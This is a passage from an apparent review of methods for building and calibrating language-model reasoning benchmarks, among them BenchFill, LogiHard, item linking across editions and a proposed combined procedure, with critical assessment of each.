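Sun and colleagues propose BenchFill, a method for filling gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty. A language model rewrites existing items to be easier or harder, and the 12 models used in the original fit then attempt each new version. Human experts check the version whose difficulty is closest to the middle of the gap. In one case, a problem about 6 black rooks on an 8-by-8 chessboard (difficulty 0.864) became a problem about 7 black rooks on a 9-by-9 board (difficulty 0.886).

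Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 33 percent on average, compared with 35 percent for perfectly placed items. The new items were on average only 0.005 from their target difficulties, but BenchFill picks the best of up to 128 versions by estimated difficulty, and the reported distance uses the same estimate. Difficulties estimated from new answers would probably be further from the targets.

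To test whether the new items help, Sun and colleagues lightly fine-tuned three models, each to improve around a gap in one AIME edition. None of the three showed a statistically significant gain on the original 30 questions. Adding one BenchFill question made the gain significant for all three models, but adding one question from a simpler rewriting method instead did not make it significant for any of them.

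However, the reported averages imply that success on the added BenchFill question rose by 72, 84 and 100 percentage points, while average success on the original 30 rose by about 1 point or less. Such a large jump on one question suggests that the training problems closely resembled it. The experiment confirms that a test can detect improvement only where it has items, but it is weak evidence that one item can represent a range of difficulty.

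Removing items can also reduce the mismatch. Sun and colleagues removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to make them more even, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. Agreement improved for five benchmarks and stayed the same for three. The average rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, although more than half of the gain came from one benchmark.

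### If the scale itself shifts

These methods assume that items keep their places on the scale. In the four-item example, suppose the item at 0.7 needs a lot of search, and a new training method makes it as easy as an item at 0.15. The largest gap then runs from 0.2 to 0.9, although the benchmark is the same. The first theorem becomes less useful too. If a new model solves the item at 0.7 but fails another at 0.71, its lead over older models changes abruptly between the two. L is then so large that the theorem allows almost any distortion.

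Adding or removing a few models doesn't test for such a shift. When Sun and colleagues left out one of their 12 models at a time, the order of the items hardly changed, with average rank correlations of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. In *RIDE*, adding five models to the original 35 also made almost no difference. But both fits used mostly the same answers, so even a very different new model could have changed the order only slightly.

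If the builder records the amount of search and the number of steps for every item, they can later refit the difficulties and check whether the items whose difficulty changed have something in common. Without these records, they would learn only that some difficulties had changed.

### LogiHard

Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, combine formal settings with adaptive testing in a system called LogiHard. It starts with an exam question that has four options and one right answer. It turns the options into statements I to IV and writes new options about which statements are true. The model has to select every correct option. If II was the right answer, the new options might include these:

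| Kind of claim | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | Only II is true | Only I is true |
| Or | I or II is true | I or III is true |
| Not | III is not true | II is not true |
| Several nots | Neither III nor IV is true | None of the four is true |

The easiest level uses only the first kind of claim, and each further level adds another. Liu and colleagues transformed 539 exam questions in this way and left 1,461 others unchanged. They then gave 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, an adaptive test on the hard questions of each type. The models scored 52 to 74 percent on the unchanged questions and 5 to 38 percent on the transformed ones. Thirty graduate-level volunteers scored 84 percent on a fixed set of 30 questions in the original form and 79.5 percent in the transformed form.

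Liu and colleagues conclude that models can judge single statements but can't reliably combine their judgements. In 58 percent of responses to transformed questions, the model stopped after finding one or two correct options.

Much of the drop could come from having more options to judge. Once a model has identified II as the right answer, each new option is easy to judge, but the model has to judge all of them correctly. If it finds the original answer 70 percent of the time and judges each of six options correctly 90 percent of the time, it will get 0.7 × 0.9^6, or 37 percent, of the transformed questions right. GLM-5's accuracy fell from 69.7 to 38.3 percent.

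The transformation may also produce wrong answer keys. LogiHard requires only that the wrong options don't follow from the passage, but then treats them as false. If a passage doesn't mention the weather, "it rained" is a wrong answer to a question about what must be true, but "it did not rain" doesn't follow either. The volunteers' high score suggests that most people understood the intended meaning, but models that apply logic more strictly could lose marks.

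The adaptive test has weaknesses too. Liu and colleagues calculated each question's difficulty from features of one model's written reasoning, such as its length and how often it used logical connectives, instead of estimating it from a response matrix. They set discrimination according to the kinds of claims in the question. They also set the chance of a lucky guess at one divided by the number of options, or 17 percent for six options. But six options allow 63 possible selections, so a random guess would succeed less than 2 percent of the time. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 5 percent, far below the assumed minimum of 17 percent. LogiHard's ability estimates therefore need checking against difficulties fitted to real answers.

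### A combined procedure

The two ways of building a test can offset some of each other's faults. No published benchmark appears to include all five steps of the procedure below.

The first step is to vary size and search separately. For grid puzzles, a builder could generate thousands of puzzles with four, five and six houses, run a conventional solver on each, and count the conflicts it encounters. At each size, the builder would keep 50 puzzles with few conflicts, 50 with some and 50 with many. If models fail more as conflicts increase among puzzles of the same size, size can't be the reason. The experiments with 3-SAT and 2-SAT provide evidence that size and search can affect models differently. Planning a benchmark this way is a proposal. Sun and colleagues describe their method mainly as a way to diagnose existing benchmarks, and suggest that builders could plan the spread of difficulty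 from the start.

The second step is to estimate difficulties from the answers of models with widely different abilities. Sun and colleagues divided a public leaderboard into ten levels and picked one model at random from each, plus one from the top and one from the bottom. Their refits support this step well, at least for models like those in the sample.

Each model should also attempt each item several times, because repeated attempts can separate very hard items from impossible ones. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving an item will usually fail a single attempt but has an 81 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 32.

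The third step is to inspect items that are much harder or easier than their formal settings predict. A builder can fit a weighted sum of size and search to item difficulty, then read the items with the largest errors. Some will have faults, such as an ambiguous clue or a grader that rejects a correct answer in an unusual format. Others will be sound, but their difficulty will depend on something the formal settings don't capture, such as familiar wording.

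Flagging items by their distance from a formal prediction is still a proposal, and the evidence for this step comes from related checks that use only models' answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* reports that up to 84 percent of the questions flagged by unusual answer patterns were problematic. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, describes a review of 20 questions that all 21 models had solved and the 20 that the fewest had solved. Two of these questions were removed and 19 were sent back for revision.

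Benchmark builders should remove only items with a confirmed fault. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) similarly treats its statistical flags as a guide to review, not proof of a defect. Deleting every surprising item would make formal complexity look like an excellent predictor, because only the items that fit its predictions would remain.

Benchmark builders should also inspect items that look too easy. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, expert review raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47 to 79 percent. The rise came from removing questions, as the model solved about the same number before the review (96 out of 202) and after it (91 out of 116). Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions the model had failed, so any faulty ones it happened to get right stayed in, which makes the new score somewhat too high.

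The fourth step is to keep some items from one edition of the benchmark to the next. Suppose the shared items had an average difficulty of 0.5 in the old edition and −0.3 in a separate fit of the new one. Adding 0.8 to every new difficulty and ability puts the editions on the same scale. This works only if the shared items have all shifted by about the same amount. If the items that need a lot of search have dropped by 1.4 and the long, simple ones by 0.2, no single correction fits both, and the builder should report the two kinds separately.

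Psychometricians have long linked tests through shared items, and AI researchers have begun to do the same. Dhar and colleagues compared languages using the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* keeps a bank of items with fixed difficulties and generates new ones only when a model is too strong or too weak for the bank. Nine reference models then each attempt every new item 40 times to place it on the old scale. This becomes unreliable when the new model is far ahead of the reference models. On an item five units above its ability, the best reference model would average only about 0.3 correct answers in 40 attempts.

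Shared models can link the parts or editions of a benchmark, as shared items do. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links the parts of a large benchmark through the results of models that answer every part. A builder could similarly rerun old models on a new edition. This requires the old models to still be available, so models with public weights are the better choice.

A handful of shared models is not enough, though. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared two versions of METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. Only seven AI systems had results on both versions. For these systems, a doubling on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.6. Costa estimates that with seven systems,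 one can reliably detect only distortions of about 25 percent or more in this relationship, and that detecting a 10 percent distortion would take about 31 systems.

The last step is to test the benchmark's predictions on models released after the difficulties were fixed. Before each release, the builder would publish forecasts for individual items based on formal settings alone, on earlier models' answers alone, and on both. The builder would then use a few of the new model's answers to estimate its ability and the rest to test the forecasts. Costa recommends fixing such tests in advance for forecasts of AI progress in general, but applying this to single reasoning items remains a proposal.
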